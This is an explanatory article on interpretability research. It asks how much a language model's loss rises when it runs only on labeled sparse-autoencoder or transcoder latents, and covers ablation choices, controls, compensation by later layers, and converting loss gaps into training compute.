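# How much of a language model's performance survives when it runs only on labeled dictionary latents

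## What does it mean to run a language model only on labeled latents?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading them directly. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside these networks, can rewrite each list as a sum of simpler parts called latents. Many latents are active only on one recognizable kind of text, such as Arabic script or strings of DNA letters, so researchers can give them short labels describing when they are active. Running the model only on labeled latents means keeping those parts of the list, deleting everything else, and having the rest of the network compute its prediction from what remains. The predictions usually get worse, and the size of the drop is one measure of how much the deleted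 parts contributed.

The motivating question, roughly as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) put it in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, is how much performance we give up if we make a model interpretable by using only the parts we can interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) had asked how much of a tiny one-layer model their interpretable parts accounted for, and described this as the question they were least able to answer.

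### The model and its loss

Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Nearly all of these models are transformers, a design that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as a chain of additions. The model first looks up a vector for each token. Then come the layers (GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 96), each with an attention step and a feedforward step. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. The feedforward step, known as a feedforward layer or MLP, transforms the vector at each token separately. Neither step overwrites the vector it receives. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, slightly simplified, one layer computes

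$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{in}} + \sum_h \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{in}}), \qquad x_{\text{out}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}),$$

where the sum runs over several attention units working in parallel. The running total is the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original token vector plus the output of every layer so far, and after the last layer a final matrix turns it into a probability for each possible next token. An activation is the vector at one such place for one token. In the residual stream of GPT-2 small, an old model that recurs throughout this literature, it has 768 entries.

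Cross-entropy loss is the standard measure of how well a model predicts. For each token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms, and a probability of one hundredth gives 4.6. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) defines a model's loss as the mean of these values over all positions in its context window. Lower is better, and a rise of 0.1 nats means the typical probability for the correct token has dropped by about 10 percent.

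### Dictionaries: sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The individual entries of an activation can be hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. In the small model studied by Bricken and colleagues, for example, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. This works as long as few features are active at once. A dictionary is an attempt to recover those directions. It contains more directions than the activation has dimensions and approximates each activation by adding up a few of them.

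The sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this in two steps. In the version of Gao and colleagues,

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

The encoder subtracts a fixed bias vector $b$ from the activation $x$ and computes one score per latent. The TopK rule keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the others to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by that latent's direction, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, adds the results and puts the bias back. Training adjusts the matrices and the bias to make the squared distance between $x$ and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ small. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) used 3,072 latents with $k = 64$ for GPT-2, so 64 scores and their directions approximate an activation of 768 numbers. Dictionaries can be far larger. Gao and colleagues trained one with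 16 million latents on GPT-4. Older SAEs, such as those in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), had no fixed $k$. They set negative scores to zero and added a penalty on the total strength, which keeps most scores at zero but also shrinks the rest.

Neither training objective measures whether the latents are understandable. Gao and colleagues and *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) both point out that a large enough dictionary could hold one direction for every activation that ever occurs and reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active latent, without teaching us anything. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the latents are readable, which has to be checked separately.

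A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder but a different target. It takes the input of a feedforward layer and predicts that layer's output, so it can replace the layer. Dunefsky and colleagues trained theirs to minimize

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

where $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output and $\lambda$ sets how heavily active latents count against it. This is a harder problem than the SAE's, as *Sparse Transformer* (2026) points out, because the SAE gets its own target as input and only has to find a sparse code for it, while the transcoder has to approximate a nonlinear function. The reward is that a transcoder offers an account of a computation, where an SAE only rewrites a value. On the other hand an SAE can sit directly on the residual stream, whereas a transcoder needs a particular component to imitate, as *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders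 for Interpretability* (2025) concedes. There are also cross-layer transcoders, which, in the description of *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), predict contributions to the outputs of all later feedforward layers as well.

### How a latent gets its label

When there are millions of latents, language models write the labels. This practice dates to 2023, when OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* covered all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model, though only a little over 1,000 of the explanations scored 0.8 or better. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a cheaper pipeline for SAE latents. The team ran the SAE over 10 million tokens of text, collected 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each that activated a given latent, marked the tokens responsible, and asked Llama 3.1 70B to describe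 the pattern. They then tested whether a second model could use the description to tell other activating excerpts from non-activating ones. In "detection" it judged whole excerpts, and in "fuzzing" it judged whether the highlighted tokens were the right ones. A label about feminine third-person pronouns and nouns scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. A vaguer label about verbs of necessity, ability, preparedness or opportunity scored 0.63 and 0.59, not much above the 0.5 expected from guessing when half the excerpts are activating.

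A latent counts as labeled here if its label passes a stated test on text that wasn't used to write it, so the size of the labeled set depends on the test. In *C²R* (2026), one model wrote each label from 15 samples and another, GPT-5-mini, judged it on 15 unseen ones. The paper reports that the judge agreed with human annotators 97.3 percent of the time. The judge may be good enough, but the samples are small. SAEBench's automated score is the share of correct guesses on 14 short windows of text, according to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025). With 14 windows, a label whose true score is 0.8 can easily get 0.7 or 0.9. This error hardly matters for the average over a dictionary, but it matters a good deal for deciding which individual latents to keep.

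An unlabeled latent can still be meaningful. Paulo and colleagues found one in Google's Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation, though it follows no simple pattern in the input text.

### Four parts of an activation

With a dictionary and a set of labels in hand, one can write any activation as

$$x = b + \sum_{i \in \text{labeled}} z_i d_i + \sum_{i \in \text{unlabeled}} z_i d_i + e,$$

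where $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, $z_i$ its strength on this token, and $e = x - \hat{x}$ the error term, which is whatever the dictionary missed. The equation holds exactly, because $e$ is by definition the leftover. For a transcoder the left side is the feedforward layer's output instead. Skip-transcoders, a variant that *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) describes, add a plain linear map from input to output, and they need a fifth term: what goes through that map belongs to no latent and has no label.

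The experiments differ in which terms they let through to the rest of the model.

| Intervention | Bias | Labeled latents | Unlabeled latents | Error term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splicing in the reconstruction | stays | stay | stay | goes |
| Selection test | stays | stay | go | goes |
| Simulation test | stays | values predicted from labels | go, or values predicted from weak labels | goes |
| Ablating the whole site to zero | goes | go | go | goes |

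Much published work on single latents does none of these things. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, sets one latent to zero at a time and leaves the error term $e$ in place. This is a sensible way to isolate one latent's effect, but it does not measure how well the model would perform without $e$.

### Loss gap and loss recovered

The loss gap is the altered model's loss minus the original model's loss on the same text. In a typical result from *MetaSAEs* (2026), splicing in an ordinary SAE with 64 active latents raised the loss by 0.087 nats from a baseline of 3.47.

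Whether 0.087 is a lot is hard to say from the number alone, and for that reason many papers report loss recovered instead. Karvonen and colleagues define it as

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0},$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the original loss, $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction in place and $H_0$ the loss with the activation set to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than zeros scores 0. The main dictionary of Bricken and colleagues recovered 79 percent for the single feedforward layer of their model, and a dictionary 32 times larger recovered 94.5 percent. They warned against reading too much into such fractions, since they expected a long tail of rare features, with each further bit of loss needing more latents than the last.

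The denominator can also inflate the score. Zeroing one feedforward layer leaves the rest of the residual stream intact, but zeroing the residual stream itself damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Suppose zeroing the stream raises the loss from 3 nats to 12. A reconstruction that adds 0.45 nats still recovers 95 percent, even though it cuts the typical probability of the correct token by more than a third. Gao and colleagues, whose GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2 percent on this measure, preferred to express the gap in terms of training compute.

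### Counting latents, variance and performance

"Most of the model is interpretable" can mean that most latents have labels, that the labeled latents cover most of the variance of the activations, or that the model performs almost as well when it runs only on the labeled latents. Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others.

In an invented example, a site has 100 latents. For simplicity, the example assumes that the error term is zero and that the latents fire independently and in perpendicular directions, so their variances add up. One latent fires on half of all tokens and contributes 100 units of variance, but later layers barely use it. Another 89 fire rarely and contribute 8 units between them. All 90 have labels that pass the test. The other 10 have no such label and contribute only 2 units, but they carry the information about sentence structure that later layers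 depend on. The loss is 3.00 nats for the intact model, 4.00 with the site zeroed, and 3.90 with only the labeled latents kept.

This site is 90 percent labeled by count, 98 percent by variance (108 of 110 units), and 10 percent by loss recovered. If the label of the enormous latent narrowly fails its test, the count falls to 89 percent and the variance share to 7 percent, but the loss barely changes, perhaps to 3.91.

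Real dictionaries come closer to this than one might expect. In many models, a few entries of the activation take on huge values at certain tokens, and most of the variance then lies along a single direction. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Across ten models, about 1 percent of latents jointly rebuilt the dominant direction, and these accounted for 2 to 66 times their proportional share of ablation importance, meaning the rise in loss from zeroing a latent. In the four models that Delisle and Tan examined further, most of that rise came from the latents' components outside the dominant direction. These components normally cancel one another, and zeroing one latent upsets the balance. Even a latent's measured effect on the loss is therefore an imperfect measure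 of the information in it.

Counting interpretable latents is the easiest of the three and probably the least informative. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, without knowing which model each came from, and saw an interpretable pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents. These counts don't measure how much the language model's predictions depend on those latents, which can only be measured by intervening on the model as it runs.

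### One site at a time

Most of these interventions change the network at a single point. Gao and colleagues worked at layer 8 of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, and five sixths of the way through GPT-4. In the setup that *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) formalizes, the reconstruction goes into the model at the insertion layer, and all the layers before and after that point run with their original weights. Even a loss gap of zero in a selection test would show only that the labeled latents at this depth are enough for the later layers to predict as well as before. It would not explain how the earlier layers produce those latents or how the later layers turn them into a prediction.

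A transcoder does replace a computation, that of a feedforward layer, but less of the model's information passes through that layer. The residual stream bypasses it, carrying the output of all earlier layers forward unchanged. A small drop in performance may therefore partly reflect how little the model depended on the layer.

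## How is the ablation experiment carried out, and which choices change its result?

A selection test keeps only the labeled latents. Researchers running one must first make several choices, such as what value to give a deleted latent, and some of these choices can change the loss gap severalfold.

### The procedure

For one site and one dictionary, the steps are these:

1. Choose the site, the dictionary and a sample of text that played no part in training the dictionary or writing the labels.
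2. Fix the label threshold, for example a score of 0.8 on unseen excerpts.
3. Run the intact model on the text and record its loss, along with the activation $x$ at every token.
4. Run the encoder on each $x$ to get the latents' strengths $z_i$. Decode all of them to get $\hat{x}$, and store the error term $e = x - \hat{x}$.
5. Replace the strength of each unlabeled latent with an uninformative value $r_i$, usually zero.
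6. Decode again, then either add the stored error term back or leave it out.
7. Put the result in place of $x$ at every token, run the remaining layers with their original weights, and subtract the intact model's loss from the new loss.

The remaining layers therefore receive

$$x' = b + \sum_{i \in \text{labeled}} z_i d_i + \sum_{i \in \text{unlabeled}} r_i d_i + \kappa e,$$

where $\kappa$ is 1 if the error term stays and 0 if it goes. With $\kappa = 1$ and every $r_i$ equal to $z_i$, the formula returns the original activation, so the loss gap should be zero up to rounding. That is a good first check of the code. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, write the change from ablating one latent with the error term kept as $(r_i - z_i)\,d_i$. At the site itself the change always lies along that latent's own direction, however complicated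 its effects become further on.

The experimenter should choose the threshold before measuring the losses, or report the gap at several thresholds. Otherwise, they could easily pick one that gives a favorable result.

The order of steps 4 and 5 also matters. If the experimenter computed the error term after deleting latents, as $x$ minus the pruned reconstruction, adding it back would restore everything deleted. The standard solution is to compute each error term on the unaltered run and hold it fixed, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* does with dictionaries at all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B. With many sites, though, this can let information from the unaltered run back in. Deleting latents at layer 5 should change the activation at layer 22, but the error term there stays the same. On that paper's prompts, the layer 22 dictionary left 53 percent of the variance unexplained, so a good deal of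 information can return this way.

With a TopK dictionary, the unlabeled latents should also be deleted after the encoder has picked its $k$ latents. Removing them earlier would let weaker labeled latents into the top $k$, so the experiment would test a different dictionary.

An experimenter who drops the error term also needs a second baseline, the full reconstruction. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) compares a reconstruction lacking one latent with the full reconstruction. Comparing it with the original activation would mix the latent's effect with that of the missing error term.

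The result can also depend on which tokens are included. Many models receive a special marker at the start of each text, and the activations there can be extreme. Delisle and Tan found that a single direction in Llama-3.1-8B accounts for 97 percent of the activation variance when the first position is included and 3 percent when it is excluded. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, reports that including or excluding special tokens can reverse the sign of a comparison on the same data.

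Studies of single latents usually measure a latent's effect at the token where it is strongest, which is a further problem because that token can differ between dictionaries. Noël trained six SAEs on Gemma-2-2B from the same starting weights, so each latent began as the same direction in all six. Between two of these SAEs, the strongest token matched for only 13.9 percent of latents. Apparent differences between dictionaries in a latent's importance made up 7.6 percent of the variance when importance was measured at each dictionary's own tokens, and no detectable share when it was measured at the same tokens for all six. A selection test that averages the loss over all tokens avoids this problem, though not the one with special tokens.

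### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

Step 5 calls for an uninformative value, and researchers use at least four.

| Ablation | Value given to an unlabeled latent | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Zero is neutral for the later layers |
| Mean | Its average over some reference text | The average is neutral, and the reference text is representative |
| Resample | Its value on a randomly chosen other input | The later layers can handle a real value in the wrong context |
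| Optimal | The constant that gives the lowest loss | The search finds that constant |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that replacing a component's value does two kinds of damage. Deletion removes the information that the original value carried about the text. Spoofing inserts false information, which either makes the input look like some other input or creates a combination that never occurred in training. Only the damage from deletion measures how much the component contributed. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all delete the same information, because none of their replacement values depends on the text, so any difference between their loss gaps comes from spoofing.

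It follows that the best constant gives the smallest gap. Let $g(a)$ be the gap with the component fixed at $a$. A method that draws its replacement $A$ at random, independently of the text, has the expected gap

$$\mathbb{E}_A[g(A)] \ge \min_a g(a),$$

since an average cannot be lower than the lowest value in it. No formula gives the best constant, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

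The differences are large. Li and Janson ablated attention heads and feedforward layers in GPT-2 small on a task where the model has to work out which of two people received something. For the median component, the gap from optimal ablation was 11.1 percent of the gap from zero ablation, 17.7 percent of the gap from resampling and 33.0 percent of the gap from mean ablation. By this reckoning, about nine tenths of the apparent importance under zero ablation was spoofing. (Their gap compares the ablated model with the intact model's predictions instead of the correct answers.)

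A scale from Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, helps explain why zero can be such a poor choice. Take a prompt and a partner with the opposite answer. If $m$ is the midpoint between a neuron's values on the two prompts and $\Delta$ is the partner's value minus the prompt's own, then setting the neuron to $v$ puts it at

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

The normal value is at $\lambda = 1$, the partner's value at $-1$ and the midpoint between them at 0. Suppose a neuron is 6 on true statements and 2 on false ones. Zeroing it on a true statement gives $\lambda = 2(4-0)/(-4) = -2$. This is not a neutral removal, because the neuron now signals "false" more strongly than it does on any false statement.

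Latents are a milder case because they are already zero on most tokens. But a latent is zero when its pattern is absent. If a latent is 4 on true statements and 0 on false ones, zeroing it on a true statement gives it the value it has on false ones, which is exactly $\lambda = -1$. Although each latent is often zero, it may be very unusual for all the unlabeled latents to be zero at once.

Mean ablation keeps a component's average and removes only the variation around it, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains for attention heads. For latents, this amounts to a change in the bias, because the unlabeled latents' averages add up to one constant vector. Mean and zero ablation differ a lot for a latent that fires on nearly every token but barely differ for rare latents. For example, a latent that fires on one token in a thousand with strength 5 has an average of 0.005.

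The same pattern shows up in whole models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the accuracy drops from zeroing selected units with the drops from setting them to their mean. The two drops correlate at 0.988 or higher in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose mean activations are close to zero. The correlation falls to 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2, whose means are often well away from zero. Much of the dictionary literature uses GPT-2. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests newer models and finds a correlation of 0.97 for attention heads and feedforward layers and at least 0.80 for neurons. A high correlation only means that the two methods rank interventions similarly, and the effects they measure can still differ in size.

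The result of resampling depends heavily on which values are replaced and what replaces them. Delisle and Tan ranked the latents of a GPT-2 dictionary by the loss from ablating each one, then checked how many of the top 50 reappeared in dictionaries trained from other random starts. The share was 5.5 percent with zero ablation, 4.0 percent with mean ablation, and 4.0 percent with values drawn from all tokens, including zeros. It was 83 percent when they left the zeros alone and replaced only the positive values with other positive values. This last variant deletes less information because it preserves when the latent fires.

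Some studies take the replacement activations from a matched prompt with one detail changed. This keeps the activations realistic, but every test needs a pair of matched prompts, which ordinary text does not provide. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) notes the usual criticisms of mean ablation, including that its effects are unpredictable and that it may remove variation the model needs. The paper still uses mean ablation because replacing activations with those from other prompts made good scores easier to get but produced circuits that the team found unsatisfying.

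Optimal ablation seems the fairest choice in principle for a selection test, because the aim is to learn how well the model can do with the labeled latents, and a single fitted vector can't carry much information about any particular text. A zero-ablation gap is easier to reproduce, but it should be read as an upper bound on the deletion effect.

### Four runs

Two parts of the activation are missing from the selection test, the unlabeled latents and the error term. To separate their effects one needs four runs, which drop neither part, one of them, the other, or both. Suppose the losses come out like this:

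| | Error term kept | Error term dropped |
|---|---|---|
| **Unlabeled latents kept** | 3.00 | 3.12 |
| **Unlabeled latents dropped** | 3.10 | 3.40 |

Dropping both parts costs 0.40 nats. Dropping the unlabeled latents costs 0.10 nats if the error term is present and 0.28 if it is already gone. Likewise, dropping the error term costs 0.12 or 0.30. The separate costs of 0.10 and 0.12 add up to only 0.22, and the other 0.18 is the interaction term:

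$$I = L_{\text{both dropped}} - L_{\text{unlabeled dropped}} - L_{\text{error dropped}} + L_{\text{neither dropped}}.$$

Nothing about the model determines how to divide these 0.18 nats between the two parts. Averaging over the two orders of removal attributes 0.19 nats to the unlabeled latents and 0.21 to the error term, but this split is only a convention. A paper that reports only the top row and the bottom left cell would show loss increases of 0.10 and 0.12 nats and miss almost half of the total.

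The table is still useful for deciding what to work on. Finding a good label for every latent would lower the loss from 3.40 to 3.12. Improving the dictionary until the labeled latents also carried what is now in the error term would lower it to 3.10. The two improvements are about equally large here, but each would look small in a test that removed only the unlabeled latents or only the error term.

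A positive interaction often means that the two parts overlap, so either can replace the other, but it can also arise because a damaged model is more fragile. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) calculates these interactions for pairs of feedforward layers in GPT-2 small, on a task that requires a later year to follow an earlier one. Layer 2 interacted positively with layers 1 and 3, so each layer in those pairs mattered more once the other was removed. Layer 0 interacted negatively with layers 1, 2 and 3, as expected in a chain, where removing an early link already deprives the later ones of part of their input.

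Negative interactions can be large. The model in *Accordion* (2026) runs some of its layers a second time. Removing the second pass of layers 7, 8 and 9 separately raised the loss by amounts that sum to 0.0247 nats, but removing all three together raised it by only 0.0081 nats. For groups of layers spaced further apart, the joint increase was within 4 percent of the sum of the separate increases.

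In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) ran experiments close to the four-run design, using dictionaries for Pythia-70M, a very small model. They studied whether the model picks the verb form that matches the subject. Fewer than 100 nodes, each a latent or an error term, accounted for most of its performance. Removing the residual stream's error terms severely disrupted the model, while removing those of the attention and feedforward steps did less harm. But the error terms were far from sufficient, since ablating only a few latents eliminated the performance even with every error term left in place.

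### Latents that cancel

Removing part of a reconstruction can do more harm than removing all of it. Suppose the activation is a vector $v$ of length 1, and $u$ is a unit vector perpendicular to it. The dictionary has two latents with unit directions at plus and minus 80 degrees to $v$:

$$d_{\pm} = \cos 80^\circ\, v \pm \sin 80^\circ\, u.$$

If both latents fire with strength $1/(2\cos 80^\circ) \approx 2.88$, their $u$ parts cancel, their $v$ parts add up to 1, and the reconstruction is perfect. Deleting one latent leaves $0.5v$ plus or minus $2.84u$, with a squared error of $0.5^2 + 2.84^2 \approx 8.3$. Deleting both leaves a reconstruction of zero, with a squared error of 1.

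This is a problem for a selection test if only one of the two latents has a good label. The test would keep that latent and drop the other, so a large vector that the model never produced would go into the later layers. The loss gap would look like evidence of important unlabeled content, even though dropping both latents might have lowered the loss.

The example is a special case of a construction by Delisle and Tan. With angle $\theta$ and an activation of length $a$, removing one latent leaves a squared error of $a^2/(4\cos^2\theta)$, which grows without limit as $\theta$ approaches 90 degrees. TopK training does not discourage such pairs, because it limits how many latents fire but not how strongly. A penalty on total strength does, because the pair needs a total strength of 5.76, while a single latent pointing along $v$ would need only 1. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to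 a GPT-2 dictionary, the share of its top 50 latents that recurred across training runs rose from 6.4 to 94.9 percent, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1 percent.

In real models, the problem comes from massive activations, Delisle and Tan's term for the huge values that put most of the variance along one dominant direction. Early feedforward layers produce these values, which make the tokens where they occur attract attention from the rest of the text. The latents that jointly reconstruct the dominant direction, roughly 38 to 106 in each model, point only partly along it, and their perpendicular components act as the $u$ parts above.

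To test this, Delisle and Tan split the contribution of each of the 50 most important latents into a part along the dominant direction and a part perpendicular to it, then removed one or the other. For Qwen-2.5-7B the rises in loss, in nats, were:

| Removal | Whole contribution | Part along the dominant direction | Perpendicular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent at a time, effects summed | 5.50 | 0.28 | 5.07 |
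| All 50 together | 5.65 | 4.43 | 1.98 |

The other columns suggest a different cause in each row, so the first column alone isn't enough to conclude that the effects simply add up. Removing one latent hurts performance because its perpendicular part no longer cancels against the others. Removing all 50 together takes away much of that imbalance, but also most of the dominant direction, which the model needs.

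A direct measure of the cancellation is the sum of the squared lengths of the latents' perpendicular parts, divided by the squared length of those parts' total. A ratio near 1 means little cancellation. For the latents most aligned with the dominant direction, the ratio ranged from 1.93 in Gemma-2-9B to 456.6 in Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with 0.89 to 0.99 for random sets of the same size.

Such latents are also often hard to label, at least in some models. In one of Delisle and Tan's tests, where 0.5 is chance, labels for the 100 most important latents in Pythia-1.4B scored 0.551. After they removed the dominant direction from the dictionary's input, labels for the new top 100 scored 0.732, but the scores fell in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. In a model like Pythia-1.4B, a label threshold would therefore probably exclude many of the latents whose removal does the most damage, for reasons that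 have little to do with unexplained concepts.

Delisle and Tan subtract the dominant direction, train the dictionary on what remains, and add the direction back to the reconstruction. This reduced the loss from splicing by up to 44 percent. A selection test would need to account separately for the component that bypasses the dictionary, because no latent or label covers it.

Opposed latents also occur along other directions. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that latents active on many tokens tend to form pairs with opposite directions, and linked others to functions such as tracking position. If a threshold removed only one latent from such a pair, the dictionary could represent that direction with only one sign.

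### Matched random latents

Deleting thousands of latents will hurt almost any model, so the increase in loss needs a control. The natural one is to delete an equally large random set of latents that fire about as often and as strongly as the unlabeled ones. Suppose deleting the unlabeled latents raises the loss by 0.10 nats. If deleting matched random sets also raises it by about 0.10, the unlabeled latents matter no more than their activity would suggest. If deleting the random sets raises it by only 0.04, the labeling procedure is missing latents that the model particularly depends on.

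Hoang and colleagues ran this control on small sets of latents that were active on nearly every prompt of a given task. In a task where the model has to learn from examples which words go with which label, ablating nine latents of a TopK dictionary at the last token of the prompt cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 percent. Across 20 random sets of nine latents, matched for firing frequency and average strength, mean accuracy stayed at 93.6 percent, with a standard deviation of 4 points. That spread is a reason to draw many random sets instead of one. In the weakest of their twelve comparisons, ablating the chosen latents lowered accuracy from 100 to 95.7 percent, but ablating random ones also lowered it by 1.7 points, so the first drop alone could overstate how much the choice of latents mattered.

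It helps to compare the ablated latents with controls whose contributions are of similar size at the tokens where the ablation takes place. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) does this for latents that respond to a single token. Ablating these latents did more damage than ablating their matched controls, even in the quarter with the weakest activations, and the difference grew with activation strength. Size alone is a poor guide to an ablation's effect, though. When Gemma-2-9B had to name the language spoken in Turkey, Guo and colleagues found that ablating one latent barely changed the probability of the right answer, while ablating another with a contribution a quarter as large raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Noël warns that dividing effects by the size of the intervention can reverse a comparison, so a paper should report whether it does this.

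The controls should also be latents, not random directions or raw entries of the activation. Gao and colleagues measured how evenly the effect of an ablation spreads over the possible next tokens, with 100 percent meaning perfectly evenly. Ablating single latents scored 10 to 14 percent and ablating raw entries scored 60 percent, so the two kinds of ablation damage the model's predictions in quite different ways.

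A reasonable control can still mislead, because the result can depend on which random baseline is used. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse* (2024) recounts an early finding that replacing an activation with its reconstruction hurts the model more than a random change of the same length does. The effect disappeared in later work that used a different random baseline.

### Compensation and confusion in later layers

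An ablation also changes what later layers compute, because it changes their input. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes a case in which knocking out one attention layer caused another to have a larger effect, which partly compensated for the removal. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds the same tendency across ordinary training text in several kinds of models, but calls it imperfect and noisy. One mechanism is a small set of neurons that erase what earlier components have written, and so have less to erase when an earlier component is ablated.

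Ahmad and colleagues think that much of this compensation is present all along. They had four models judge statements as true or false and found one or two neurons in each that carried a little over half of the verdict. Then they turned that signal down in steps and measured the contribution $E_r$ of later neurons and other directions. On the scale $\lambda$ from above, the contributions followed a nearly straight line,

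$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda,$$

for 68 of the 81 they tested. In 52 cases $\gamma_r$ was negative. Such a "counterweight" pushes against the signal in the intact model as well, and an ablation merely releases it. (The team had picked candidates whose outputs favored or suppressed words for truth and falsity, so the proportion says little about neurons in general.) A backup that switched on only after the damage would have given a bent line instead, flat at first and then rising.

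A loss gap can therefore understate what the unlabeled latents contributed directly. Suppose they add 3 units to the correct token's score and a later counterweight responds by subtracting 1. Removing the latents also removes that response, so the score falls by only 2. This correctly measures the change in the model's performance, but the latents' direct contribution was 3. The gap can also overstate their contribution. The later layers were trained on activations in which labeled and unlabeled latents occur together, so with only the labeled ones they may predict worse than the missing information alone would explain. A single loss gap includes both effects, which can't be relied on to cancel out.

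Compensation also makes testing one latent at a time a poor substitute for the selection test, because a backup can look useless while the main component is working. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tries to find the known backup heads in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by their individual ablation effects placed a true backup above another head 60 to 75 percent of the time, depending on the replacement value. A ranking that accounted for what else was missing did so 94 to 97 percent of the time. Unlabeled latents could likewise each seem harmless to remove until the others are gone.

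## How is a loss gap turned into an amount of training compute?

A selection test produces a loss gap, such as 0.40 nats, which means little without knowing how hard it is to lower the loss on that text, starting from that model. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its own models on one fixed dataset. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99 and GPT-4's was about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), so a generation of progress lowered the loss on that dataset by about 0.08. The ordinary dictionary in *MetaSAEs* raised the loss by a similar number of nats, 0.087, but this doesn't show that it sets its model back by a generation, because the text and the model were different.

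Loss recovered divides the gap by the increase in loss from ablating the whole site, which gives a percentage but doesn't solve this problem. The alternative is to estimate how much training compute is needed to reach the same loss.

### GPT-4 with a dictionary spliced in

Gao and colleagues reported both measures for the same dictionary, which had 16 million latents. They trained it on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's residual stream activations, taken five sixths of the way through the network. They then spliced in its reconstructions, using contexts of only 64 tokens. This kept every latent, labeled or not, and removed only the error term.

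The dictionary recovered 98.2 percent of the loss relative to zero ablation, but the altered GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with one tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

The two figures don't contradict each other, because zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that almost anything scores well against it. The remaining layers receive the same input everywhere and can do little better than make the same guess everywhere. Even a much weaker model would get a high score. Suppose a large model has a loss of 2 nats, a much weaker one has a loss of 3, and zeroing the large model's residual stream raises its loss to 12. If we put the weaker model's loss into the formula for loss recovered, it gets

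$$\frac{12 - 3}{12 - 2} = 90\%.$$

A 90 percent score can therefore go with a drop from one class of model to another.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still reports loss recovered against zero ablation for dictionaries on the residual stream, where the problem is worst. This baseline doesn't affect how dictionaries rank at one site in one model, since every score has the same denominator. But the percentage misleads readers who take it as the share of the model that the dictionary has captured.

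### Deriving the conversion

When developers train a series of models with increasing compute $C$, the loss usually falls along a smooth curve, which they often describe with a formula of the form

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

The floor $E$ is the part of the loss that no amount of training would remove, because text is not perfectly predictable. The developers fit the constants $A$ and $\alpha$ to their measurements, and a small $\alpha$ means the loss falls slowly.

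Let $C_0$ be the compute that went into the original model, and let $R = A\,C_0^{-\alpha}$ be its loss above the floor. An intervention with a loss gap of $d$ brings the loss to $E + R + d$. An ordinary model with the same loss needs an amount of compute $C'$ such that

$$E + A\,C'^{-\alpha} = E + R + d.$$

Subtracting $E$ and dividing both sides by $R$ gives

$$\left(\frac{C'}{C_0}\right)^{-\alpha} = 1 + \frac{d}{R},$$

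and so the compute-equivalent fraction is

$$\frac{C'}{C_0} = \left(1 + \frac{d}{R}\right)^{-1/\alpha}.$$

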